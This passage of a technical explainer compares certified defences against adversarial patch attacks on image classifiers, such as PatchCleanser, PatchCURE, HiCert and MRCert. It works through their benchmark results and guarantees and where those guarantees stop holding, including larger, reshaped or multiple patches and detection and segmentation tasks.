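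Very little of the lead comes from extra pretraining. The original PatchCleanser transformer was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, as well as the standard ImageNet training set. A ViT-B pretrained as a masked autoencoder without the extra photographs certified 61.1% of images, compared with the original's 62.1%, and had a clean accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 83.9%.

The choice between a ResNet and a transformer matters more, especially for smoothing. ViP applies smoothing to a ViT-B that was also pretrained as a masked autoencoder, so it is closely comparable to this version of PatchCleanser. For ResNet-50, the best smoothing result is 18.3%, from Salman and colleagues' retraining.

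| Base network | Smoothing, certified | PatchCleanser, certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 53.1% | 34.8 points |
| ViT-B | 40.4% | 61.1% | 20.7 points |

When both defences use a ViT-B, less than half of PatchCleanser's original 48-point lead over smoothing remains. The transformer raised smoothing's certified accuracy by 22 points and PatchCleanser's by eight. Smoothing probably had more to gain because it shows the classifier only a narrow band at a time, which hides much more of the image than PatchCleanser's masks do.

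The ResNet-50 comparison is less even. PatchCleanser's network was trained with a newer recipe and reached 80.1% clean accuracy without a defence, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in Salman and colleagues' tests. This four-point advantage is unlikely to explain a 35-point difference in certified accuracy.

PatchGuard and PatchCURE allow a more direct test, because both can use the same network with small receptive fields. Xiang and colleagues compared them on six such networks, with all the attention layers restricted in the transformers:

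| Network | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified | PatchCURE, clean | PatchCURE, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, two-column groups | 76.9% | 23.1% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| ViT-B, one-column groups | 75.2% | 29.9% | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B, 2×2 groups | 69.6% | 33.0% | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 60.4% | 27.6% | 65.4% | 42–44% |
| BagNet-33 | 67.2% | 24.0% | 70.8% | 42–44% |
| BagNet-45 | 67.9% | 16.0% | 72.4% | 35% |

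The ranges are there because the PatchCURE paper gives 44.1% for BagNet-17 and 42.2% for BagNet-33 in one table and the reverse in another.

The fastest PatchCURE versions beat PatchGuard's original 26.0% by up to 21 points. On the same network, the one-column version is still 17 points ahead, so most of the gain comes from replacing robust masking with double masking.

The certification rules help explain why. PatchGuard checks whether the correct class still wins after losing two windows of evidence, one to the patch and one to the masking rule, while a rival class loses only the window under the patch. Double masking removes both windows from both classes. If both defences use the same non-negative evidence, and the masks are the same size as the windows, double masking therefore certifies every image that PatchGuard does, and usually more.

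The difference may still overstate PatchCURE's advantage, because Xiang and colleagues trained these networks with random masks, which suits double masking. PatchGuard would probably certify more images after its own extra training stage.

Double masking also takes more time on some networks. On the one-column transformer, the two defences are nearly equal in speed, with PatchCURE processing 182.0 images per second and PatchGuard 188.7. On BagNet-17, PatchCURE is slower, at 115.1 images per second against PatchGuard's 181.2, probably because the finer grid of features requires many more masks.

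A larger base network can also certify more images, but it isn't always better than restricting fewer layers. ViT-Large, which has 24 attention layers, certified 47.7% at 58 images per second with all of them restricted. ViT-B with k = 9 ran at the same speed and certified about one percentage point less, using less than half the memory.

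## What can be certified about an image that may already carry a patch?

A defender can sometimes prove that a received image gets the same label as its unpatched original, without having the original or knowing where the patch is. Such a proof does not show that the label is correct. Column smoothing, the version of derandomised smoothing that uses bands, can provide one unmodified. PatchCleanser loses its certificate when a patch fools the classifier, and MRCert uses more masks to overcome this.

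The usual certificate starts from a clean, labelled image x and covers every image in A(x), the set of images an attacker can make from x with one patch. But a deployed system receives an unlabelled image x̂ that may be clean or attacked.

### Reversing the certificate

If an attacker turned the original image x into x̂ by changing the pixels in one square, changing those pixels back turns x̂ into x, so x is in A(x̂). A defence that gives every image in A(x̂) the same label therefore gives that label to x. Zhou and colleagues build MRCert on this argument and credit it to Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), whose *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* deals with systems that label every pixel.

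For column smoothing, the defender only has to apply the usual vote test to the received image. The test compares the leading label with its rivals, so it doesn't need the correct label. Suppose the received image is the CIFAR-10 image with 26 votes for dog and 6 for cat. A 5×5 patch can change eight votes, so the original had at least 18 votes for dog and at most 14 for cat, and smoothing would have labelled it "dog" too.

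That label may still be wrong. Suppose the original shows a dog but gets 18 votes for cat and 14 for dog. Smoothing labels it "cat", but the lead is too small for a certificate. An attacker who turns eight dog votes into cat votes changes the count to 26 for cat and 6 for dog, which is enough for a certificate. The certificate is sound because the original also gets the label "cat", but the attacker has made a label that was already wrong look reliable.

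An attacker can also prevent the defender from issuing a certificate. A patch may change an image's votes from 26 for dog and 6 for cat to 18 and 14. Smoothing still returns "dog", but with a lead of only four votes, the defender can't rule out that a patch produced that label.

For the certificate to survive every attack, the original image needs about twice the usual lead in votes. On CIFAR-10 the lead must be 32, so all 32 bands must agree, and even then the tie rule allows only the lowest-numbered label. On ImageNet, with 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, the right label needs about 212 of the 224 votes if the others all go to one rival, compared with about 162 for an ordinary certificate.

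Round-trip certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that the defence labels correctly and for which it is guaranteed to return the same label, with a certificate, after any allowed attack. Zhou and colleagues measured it for VOT, a recent form of column smoothing. Against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, VOT certified 41.2% of clean images, but its round-trip certified accuracy was 12.1%.

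### Alerts from disagreeing predictions

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first defence with a detection certificate, which guarantees either the right label or an alert. To protect MNIST digits against 5×5 patches, the defence covers a 7×7 square of the image at each of 22 × 22 = 484 positions and classifies each masked image. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so a 3×3 block of neighbouring positions hides the patch completely.

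In the simplest version, the defence looks for 3×3 blocks in which all nine predictions agree. If all these blocks give the same label, it returns that label. If two of them give different labels, it raises an alert.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean digit correctly at all nine positions that hide the patch. The attacker can't change these predictions, so at least one block always supports the right label. If the attack creates a block for another label, the defence raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the right label.

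A few scattered errors on a clean image do no harm because they don't fill a block, but a cluster of identical errors causes a false alert. The full version drops the classifier's lowest confidence value in each block, averages the rest, and counts the block only if the average reaches a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but may let attacks through.

PatchCensor applies the idea to vision transformers. It hides groups of tokens and raises an alert unless all the predictions agree. Hiding tokens leaves far fewer positions to check than moving a mask one pixel at a time. PatchVeto was an earlier version of the same defence.

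In Huang (2023), *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach*, a fine-tuned PatchCensor certified 69.4% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch but raised alerts on about 24% of clean images. On German traffic signs, fine-tuning increased certified accuracy from 40.9% to 70.3%. About 29% of clean signs triggered an alert, although the network labelled 97.1% of all clean signs correctly.

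Clean accuracy in these results includes correct labels that come with an alert. Huang reports 82.7% on ImageNet by this measure, but only 69.4% of clean images get the right label without an alert. The lower figure equals the certified accuracy because both require the right label under every mask. PatchCleanser, which never raises an alert, labels many more than 69.4% of clean images correctly but certifies fewer images.

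Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave Minority Reports the same masks as PatchCleanser. Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%, but when both defences had a clean accuracy of around 84%, each certified about 60% of images. Much of detection's apparent advantage therefore comes from accepting more false alerts.

### What the absence of an alert proves

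An attacked image can pass the agreement test with a wrong label. Huang gives the example of a photo of a mud turtle. PatchCensor's votes were 69 for "mud turtle" and 53 for "terrapin", a similar animal, so it had the right label but raised an alert. After an attack, all 122 votes were for "terrapin", and PatchCensor accepted the wrong label.

The mask that hid the patch must have produced the label "terrapin" on the clean photo too. If a received image raises no alert, this proves only that the original also gets the returned label under some mask. Column smoothing can prove more because it requires a lead in votes too large for one patch to have created.

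Huang argues that such failures are ordinary classifier errors and that tests on clean data can estimate how often they happen. The fine-tuned PatchCensor correctly labelled 91.4% of the clean ImageNet images that triggered no alert. But an attacker can choose images on which the masked predictions disagree, then use the patch to make those predictions agree. The 91.4% therefore doesn't measure how reliable the accepted labels are under attack.

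### HiCert and images with inconsistent predictions

The turtle photo is an inconsistent image, meaning that at least one mask leads to a wrong label. The agreement rule can certify only consistent images. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend detection certificates to many inconsistent ones. Their method, HiCert, uses the classifier's confidence in each masked prediction and a threshold τ:

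- It certifies a labelled test image if every wrong masked prediction has a confidence below τ.
- It raises an alert on a received image if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or has a confidence below τ.

To see why this works, suppose an attack on a certified image produces a wrong label. The prediction under the mask that hides the patch is the same as before the attack. If that prediction is right, it differs from the unmasked prediction and triggers an alert. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which also triggers an alert. With τ = 0.8, HiCert would catch the attack on the turtle photo if all the "terrapin" predictions on the clean photo had a confidence below 0.8.

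HiCert also gives a stronger guarantee than PatchCensor for images that the classifier already mislabels. PatchCensor's theorem guarantees an alert only if the attack changes the label, so an attacker can keep the wrong label and use the patch to suppress the alert. HiCert guarantees an alert for any wrong label on a certified image. With τ = 0.8, it certified 93.8% of all ImageNet images, including 11.9% that the classifier had mislabelled. The agreement rule could not certify any mislabelled images.

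The drawback is a large number of false alerts. The table compares HiCert with the agreement rule and PatchGuard++, which ignores disagreements from low-confidence predictions. All three use the same network and masks, with 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. The table gives false alerts as a share of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Defence | Certified accuracy | False alerts | Clean images labelled correctly without an alert | Accuracy on clean images without an alert |
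|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 77.9% | 84.7% |
| Agreement rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 97.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | 98.6% |

With τ = 0.8 for both methods, HiCert certifies 82.0% of images and accepts 42.4% with the right label, while PatchGuard++ certifies 42.4% and accepts 82.0%. HiCert treats uncertain predictions as a reason for an alert, and PatchGuard++ disregards them.

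With τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image but also raise an alert on every image, so certified accuracy alone can't show which detection defence is better. A threshold of 0.5 seems more practical than 0.8 for most uses, since it already certifies 8.6 points more than the agreement rule and raises about half as many false alerts as 0.8.

Some images stay uncertified even at τ = 0.9. When a mask covers the dial of a combination lock, the classifier predicts "padlock" with 0.95 confidence. In another photo, masking a flag leaves a church as the main object, and the classifier predicts "church" with 0.96 confidence.

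Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images from each dataset with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. At every patch size on ImageNet, the attack got past the agreement rule on more than a quarter of the images, while HiCert with τ = 0.8 stopped it on more than 80%. The attack targeted only the classifier, so one that also targeted the defences might succeed more often on images without a certificate.

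HiCert's certificate requires the true label, so a deployed system can only use its alert rule. If a received image triggers no alert, either the predicted label is right or HiCert could not have certified the image before any patch was added. With τ = 0.8, HiCert could not certify 6.2% of the ImageNet test images, but an attacker who can choose the image may look for one of these.

### When forced alerts matter

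An attacker can usually trigger an alert on purpose, because the patch only has to make some masked predictions disagree. Whether this helps the attacker depends on the response to the alert. Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint that uses face recognition to decide whom to examine less closely. A wanted person who triggers an alert there by wearing a patch is inspected more closely, which they want to avoid. With a driverless car, forcing an alert may be enough for the attacker, unless the car can get the information it needs from another source.

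Even at the checkpoint, staff need time to deal with the alerts. On clean ImageNet images, including those the classifier mislabels, the agreement rule raises an alert 24.1% of the time, and HiCert with τ = 0.8 does so 56.6% of the time. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch and the alert rates on clean images were similar, staff would see about 240 alerts on clean images for each attacked image with the agreement rule, and about 565 with HiCert. They might start to ignore the alerts, and an attacker could add to their workload by triggering more.

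CrossCert, an earlier defence by members of the same group, prevents forced alerts on some images. It runs two different types of recovery defence and compares their labels. If both have a recovery certificate for an image, no patch can change either label, so the two always agree and no patch can trigger an alert. This guarantee is called unwavering certification. If only one defence has a certificate, that defence still returns the right label under attack, so the other either agrees or causes an alert.

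CrossCert's unwavering guarantee can't cover more images than the weaker of its two recovery defences certifies. One of them, the smoothing defence VOT, certified 41.2% of ImageNet images in the later MRCert tests. For detection, CrossCert certified 64.8%, compared with 69.4% for PatchCensor, and it is the slower of the two because it runs both recovery defences.

### How MRCert certifies attacked images

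PatchCleanser's check doesn't work well on received images, because the defender doesn't have the true label. The natural substitute is the unmasked prediction, so the defender checks whether every pair of masks gives that label. A clean image can pass, but if a patch has changed the unmasked prediction on an image that passed when clean, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label and the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns the right label in this case, but the defender can't prove that it is the original image's label.

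Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to certify such images. It chooses a label in up to four steps:

1. If the unmasked label stays the same under every pair of masks, MRCert returns it.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added.
3. If there is none, it looks for two masks whose shared label stays the same when any two more are added.
4. If this also fails, it returns the unmasked label.

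MRCert certifies a received image if the label predicted without masks stays the same under every combination of three masks, or if the label predicted under some single mask stays the same when any three others are added. Only the second condition can certify an image with a successful patch.

Suppose mask a meets this condition with the label "dog". Any possible original differs from the received image only inside one patch-sized square, and some mask h hides that square. With both a and h applied, the two images are identical, so the original also gives "dog", even with two more masks added. Each of the first three steps accepts a label only if the prediction keeps that label under any two extra masks. Those two can be a and h, so no label except "dog" can pass. "Dog" passes by the third step at the latest, so MRCert returns it for the original too.

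MRCert's round-trip condition is the one that PatchCleanser needs against two patches: the right label under every combination of four masks. In the tests, MRCert used PatchCURE's network with one-column groups. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask hides three of the 14 columns, so four masks can hide 12 of them. This helps explain the low round-trip figures on ImageNet:

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
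|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | not possible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

For 32-pixel patches, MRCert has only a small advantage over smoothing in round-trip accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 VOT scored slightly higher, with 28.6% against 28.2%. MRCert's higher clean accuracy is a clearer benefit. Different training might improve its results, because the network was trained on images with only one or two masks.

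Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches and ran MRCert and PatchCURE on the results. The 32-pixel patches fooled the undefended network every time. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% of the images but certified none, while MRCert recovered it for 49.0% and certified 24.8%. With 16-pixel patches, PatchCURE recovered 67.6% and certified 12.8%, but the patch had failed to fool the network on every image it certified. MRCert recovered 62.4% and certified 44.2%. PatchCURE is the better choice for a user who only wants the right label. MRCert is useful if the system can treat certified answers differently, for example by acting on them without asking a person.

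The attack optimised its patches on the undefended network and was not designed to prevent certificates. An attack designed to prevent them might bring the 24.8% closer to the guaranteed 15.6%, although the two figures come from different sets of images.

The tests also don't show how many certified answers were wrong, which such a user would need to know. All of MRCert's reported certified accuracies count only certificates on correct labels. As with column smoothing, an attacker may be able to get a certificate for a label that the defence already got wrong on the original image. MRCert mislabelled 18.7% of clean ImageNet images, so this may be possible for some of them.

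The proof also assumes that the received image is at most one patch away from a clean one. If the received image carries two separate patches, the original is not in A(x̂), so a certificate for the received image no longer guarantees that the original gets the same label.

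## Which attacks and tasks fall outside the guarantees?

A patch certificate assumes that the attacker changes only one region of the image, that this region fits the size and shape the defender planned for, that every other pixel is unchanged, and that the system returns a single label. If one of these assumptions fails, the defence may still give the right answer, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Changing the defence's settings can sometimes restore the guarantee. In other cases, such as when a patch hides the whole object, perhaps no classifier could give one.

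### Larger patches

The standard ImageNet patch is a seventh as wide as the image. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, the patch corresponds to a sticker about 11 centimetres wide. A larger sticker is outside the threat model.

PatchCleanser's proof can fail if a patch is even one pixel wider than the masks were designed for. The first two masks along each axis cover pixels 0 to 63 and 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64, so each of these masks leaves a one-pixel strip of it visible. About 4% of the possible positions of a 33×33 patch have a gap like this, and the attacker can choose one of them. A one-pixel strip is probably too small to change most predictions, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

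A defender can plan for larger patches from the start and accept fewer certificates. Xiang and colleagues measured the cost for PatchGuard on CIFAR-10, where an 8×8 patch covers 6.2% of the image:

| Network | Certified, 5×5 patch | Certified, 8×8 patch |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-17 | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-18 on bands | 57.7% | 41.8% |

Among the BagNets, small receptive fields help more as the patch grows. PatchGuard's formula implies that an 8×8 patch can corrupt 100 of BagNet-33's features but only 49 of BagNet-9's. Column smoothing works fairly well until the patch nears the maximum width the method can handle, and Levine and Feizi report that it kept a high certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 9×9 patches.

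### Other shapes

A certificate for a square covers every shape that fits inside the square, but a shape with the same area may not fit. A diamond of 25 pixels is seven pixels across, so it needs a certificate for 7×7 squares. A 32-pixel-wide square sticker turned by 45 degrees needs a certificate for a square about 46 pixels wide, which covers 4.2% of an ImageNet image instead of 2%.

Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks trained with interval bounds on square patches also resist other shapes. They reran the certification check on their largest networks for each new shape. The test therefore measures how well the training transfers, since the original certificates for squares do not carry over by themselves.

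All shapes had the same number of pixels as the square, except some rectangles that had slightly more. For rectangles, the table gives the worst result among several proportions. All figures are certified accuracies.

| Dataset and patch area | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 pixels | 91.6% | – | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| MNIST, 16 pixels | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
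| MNIST, 25 pixels | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 pixels | 50.8% | – | 46.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

Chiang and colleagues call the transfer to other patch shapes surprisingly good, and this holds for compact shapes such as diamonds and parallelograms, which lower certified accuracy by at most about six points. On CIFAR-10, 16-pixel rectangles lower it by 7.9 points, more than the 6% maximum the paper states. On MNIST, 25-pixel lines reduce certified accuracy by nearly half.

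They attribute the larger losses to the extra pixels in some rectangles and to the small overlap between lines and the squares used in training. The size of MNIST images may also matter, because a 25-pixel line crosses almost all of a 28-pixel image and can cut through or connect several strokes of a digit.

Long patches do much less harm if the defender knows their shape. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchGuard against nine patch shapes, each covering 4% to 5% of the image, and matched the window of removed features to each shape. On ImageNette, certified accuracy was 79.4% for a 48×48 square and between 78.0% and 80.7% for the rectangles. On ImageNet, it was 14.2% for the square and between 11.7% and 15.3% for the rectangles. Rotating the 16×144 strip by 90 degrees changed certified accuracy by about two points on each dataset.

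PatchGuard needs a much larger window if the defender doesn't know the patch's shape. A 48×48 patch can corrupt an 8×8 window of BagNet-17's features, while a 16×144 strip can corrupt a 4×20 window. A single window that covers the strip in either orientation would have to measure 20×20, which is 400 of the 676 features. PatchCleanser avoids such large windows by using masks of several shapes together, but it then certifies fewer images.

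### Several patches

The simplest way to handle two patches is to treat them as one region large enough to contain both. This works if the patches are close together, but if they are in opposite corners, the region is the whole image and the defender can't certify anything.

One of two alternatives that Xiang and colleagues suggest for PatchGuard is to remove the strongest individual features for each class instead of the strongest window, so that the corrupted features can lie anywhere. The limit on a rival class's evidence stays the same, but the correct class loses more. If its evidence along a row is 6, 1, 6, 1, 6, 1, removing the strongest window of two features removes 7, while removing the two strongest features removes 12. Two 32-pixel patches can corrupt 72 features of BagNet-17, so the correct class could lose those and then the 72 strongest of the rest, together more than a fifth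 of the grid.

The other option is to limit the size of each vote or feature, as derandomised smoothing and Clipped BagNet do. But several patches can affect almost as large a share of the votes on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. With 19-pixel bands, two 32-pixel patches can touch 100 of the 224 bands, so nearly all the bands must vote for the same class to certify a prediction.

PatchCleanser's method for two patches extends to any number K by applying K masks at once, or 2K for certification, but the number of mask combinations grows very quickly with K. The next table assumes 36 masks and patches of up to 32×32 pixels. It includes combinations that repeat a mask, and counts different orders of the same masks only once.

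| Patches | Combinations in the first round | Combinations to certify an image | Most of the image hidden at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 | 16% |
| 2 | 666 | 82,251 | 33% |
| 3 | 8,436 | 4,496,388 | 49% |

For three patches, the worst combinations hide about half the picture, and fewer, larger masks would hide even more.

As patches become smaller and more numerous, the attack becomes an attack on scattered pixels. Chiang and colleagues compared their interval-bound defence for this case with Levine and Feizi's earlier method, randomised ablation. The table gives certified accuracy against an attacker who can change any 1, 4 or 10 pixels.

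| Dataset and defence | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interval bounds | 96.0% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| MNIST, randomised ablation | 90.3% | 79.1% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | 40.0% | 31.2% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, randomised ablation | 68.6% | 61.3% | 45.0% |

The ranking on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the networks, because randomised ablation used a ResNet-18 and the interval-bound defence used a small fully connected network. Ten pixels is fewer than the 25 in a standard CIFAR-10 patch. A defender can therefore drop the assumption that the changed pixels are adjacent, but only for small numbers of pixels.

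### Changes to the whole image

Derandomised smoothing, PatchGuard and PatchCleanser all need part of the image to stay unaltered. If an attacker changes every pixel slightly, every band, feature and masked copy depends on altered pixels, so none of these defences gives a guarantee.

Levine and Feizi tested whether column smoothing makes a classifier especially vulnerable to small changes across the whole image, since these can influence all the votes at once. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with the iterative fast gradient sign method, using 50 steps that each changed a pixel by up to 0.5/255 of the brightness range. The smoothed classifier did worse than an undefended ResNet-18, though they describe the effect as not dramatic. Because the vote count has no usable derivative, they attacked the average of the class probabilities instead. A better attack might find a larger difference.

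Interval bounds and CROWN-IBP can also certify predictions against small changes to the whole image if the check gives every pixel a narrow interval. This requires a separate certificate, and training a network to resist patches does not guarantee that many images will receive one.

A physical sticker can also break the assumption that everything outside the patch stays the same. It may cast a shadow, reflect light onto the object or cause the camera to adjust its exposure, each of which changes pixels beyond the sticker's edge. Small changes may have little effect on the classifier, but a patch certificate does not cover them.

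Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an image altered by more than a certificate allows for can still look natural, get a wrong label and receive a strong certificate. They tested certificates from CROWN-IBP and other defences against small changes to the whole image, but not patch certificates. The certificates were technically correct, because they guaranteed only that all images close to the altered one get the same label.

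A user could easily mistake such a certificate for evidence that the label is right. Levine and Feizi warn that provable guarantees may make people overconfident, and that a guarantee of robustness does not guarantee correctness.

### When the patch hides the answer

No method can correctly certify every image. Suppose two photos show the same lawn, one with a golf ball and the other with a tennis ball, and differ only inside a 32×32 square. A patch of that size can turn either photo into the other. If the first photo has a recovery certificate for "golf ball" against such patches, the classifier must also return "golf ball" for the second, so at most one of the two photos can count towards certified accuracy.

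Alerts don't solve this problem. A detection certificate for the first photo requires the system to answer "golf ball" or raise an alert for the second, so the clean photo of the tennis ball gets either a wrong label or a false alert.

Exact pairs like this are probably rare in test sets, but a patch that covers the whole object causes a similar problem. Xiang and colleagues show five ImageNette photos, including ones of a golf ball, a parachute and a chainsaw, in which a 96×96 block hides the object. They consider these photos almost impossible to classify and attribute part of PatchGuard's decline against large patches to the difficulty of the task itself.

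PatchGuard nevertheless certified about half of ImageNette's images against patches of this size. A certificate has to hold for every patch position, including directly over the object, so the certified images must show either an object too large for the patch to hide or a background that indicates the class. With only ten classes, a background such as open sky may be enough to identify a parachute.

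It is hard to tell how many uncertified images no defence could certify, but comparing defences gives a partial answer. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images and PatchCleanser 62.1%. At least 36% of the images therefore contained enough information to be certified, and PatchGuard failed on them because of its method or its network. PatchCleanser's failures on the remaining 38% could come from either its method or the images, and Saha and colleagues found both kinds.

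A patch can also contain a picture of another object. If someone pastes a photo of a cat beside a dog, "dog" is still the only correct answer under the threat model, though a person might reasonably name both animals. This problem comes from requiring a single label per image, which many vision systems don't do.

### Object detection, segmentation and several labels

*Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, surveys 17 certified patch defences from about three years of research. Fourteen are for image classification, two for object detection and one for segmentation. The paper also gives an example of an attack that misleads a lane-detection system, but none of the 17 defences is for that task.

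An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes. An attacker may want to hide an object, add a false one or move a box, so a guarantee about a single label is not enough. The survey lists DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker as the two certified defences for this task.

With masking, it is easier to guarantee that a patch won't hide an object than that it won't create a false detection. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in a clean image under every mask. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that covers it still produces the same boxes as before, including the pedestrian's. A defender who keeps the boxes from all the masked copies therefore can't miss the pedestrian. But the patch remains visible in other copies and may create false boxes there, which the defender also keeps. This approach therefore doesn't prevent false detections, which could make a car brake for pedestrians who don't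 exist.

As Zheng and colleagues' benchmark showed, certified detectors can also do worse than the best uncertified ones when the attacker doesn't know the defence.

Segmentation systems label every pixel, for example as road, car or pavement. A defender can certify some pixels of an image and not others, so the natural measure is the share of certified pixels. Masks cause a new difficulty because they cover some of the pixels the system has to label, so it must infer those labels from the surroundings. This is easier in the middle of a road than at the edge of a small object. The segmentation defence in the survey is DemaskedSmoothing, by Yatsura and colleagues.

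Systems that list several objects in an image, such as those protected by PatchDEMUX, decide separately whether each label applies. An attacker may try to remove correct labels or add false ones. Double masking can certify the decisions one by one, so an image may have a certificate for "car" but not for "bicycle". Even when neither decision has a certificate, a single patch can't change both if "car" is vulnerable only to a patch on the left and "bicycle" only to one on the right.

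Certifying that the right label stays among a model's top few predictions is easier than certifying that it stays first, and most of the gain can come from allowing one extra label. On ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified that PatchGuard would keep the right label first for 26.0% of images, in the top two for 43.8% and in the top five for 52.9%. This suggests that in many cases where first place couldn't be certified, only one rival could overtake the right label.

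Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free text, would need a different definition of success. Two differently worded answers may both be right, so the defender would have to decide which answers count as the same before counting votes or checking whether all the answers agree.

### Use in real systems

Defences that do well on test images still have to fit into larger systems. Xiang and colleagues ended their 2023 survey by asking industry whether there was any opportunity to evaluate certified defences on real systems. They also listed the limits on computation in such systems as unknown. This suggests that tests outside research were at least rare then.

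Running time was their main concern. They estimated that certified defences in general need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. Without knowing how long a real system can take, researchers can't tell whether a defence needs to be twice as fast or 40 times as fast.

The guarantees cover an image classifier but not the complete system that uses it. In a car, the classifier passes its labels to software that plans and controls the car's movements. A certificate for a stop sign guarantees the label in one image, but not that the car stops. The planning software might ignore a correct label, or recover from a wrong one by using later images or another sensor. Certifying the car's behaviour would require a proof that covers all these parts together.

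Levine and Feizi note that these defences could also make it harder for people to resist excessive surveillance, for instance if a camera system could still recognise someone wearing an adversarial patch. They expect the safety benefits to outweigh this risk.
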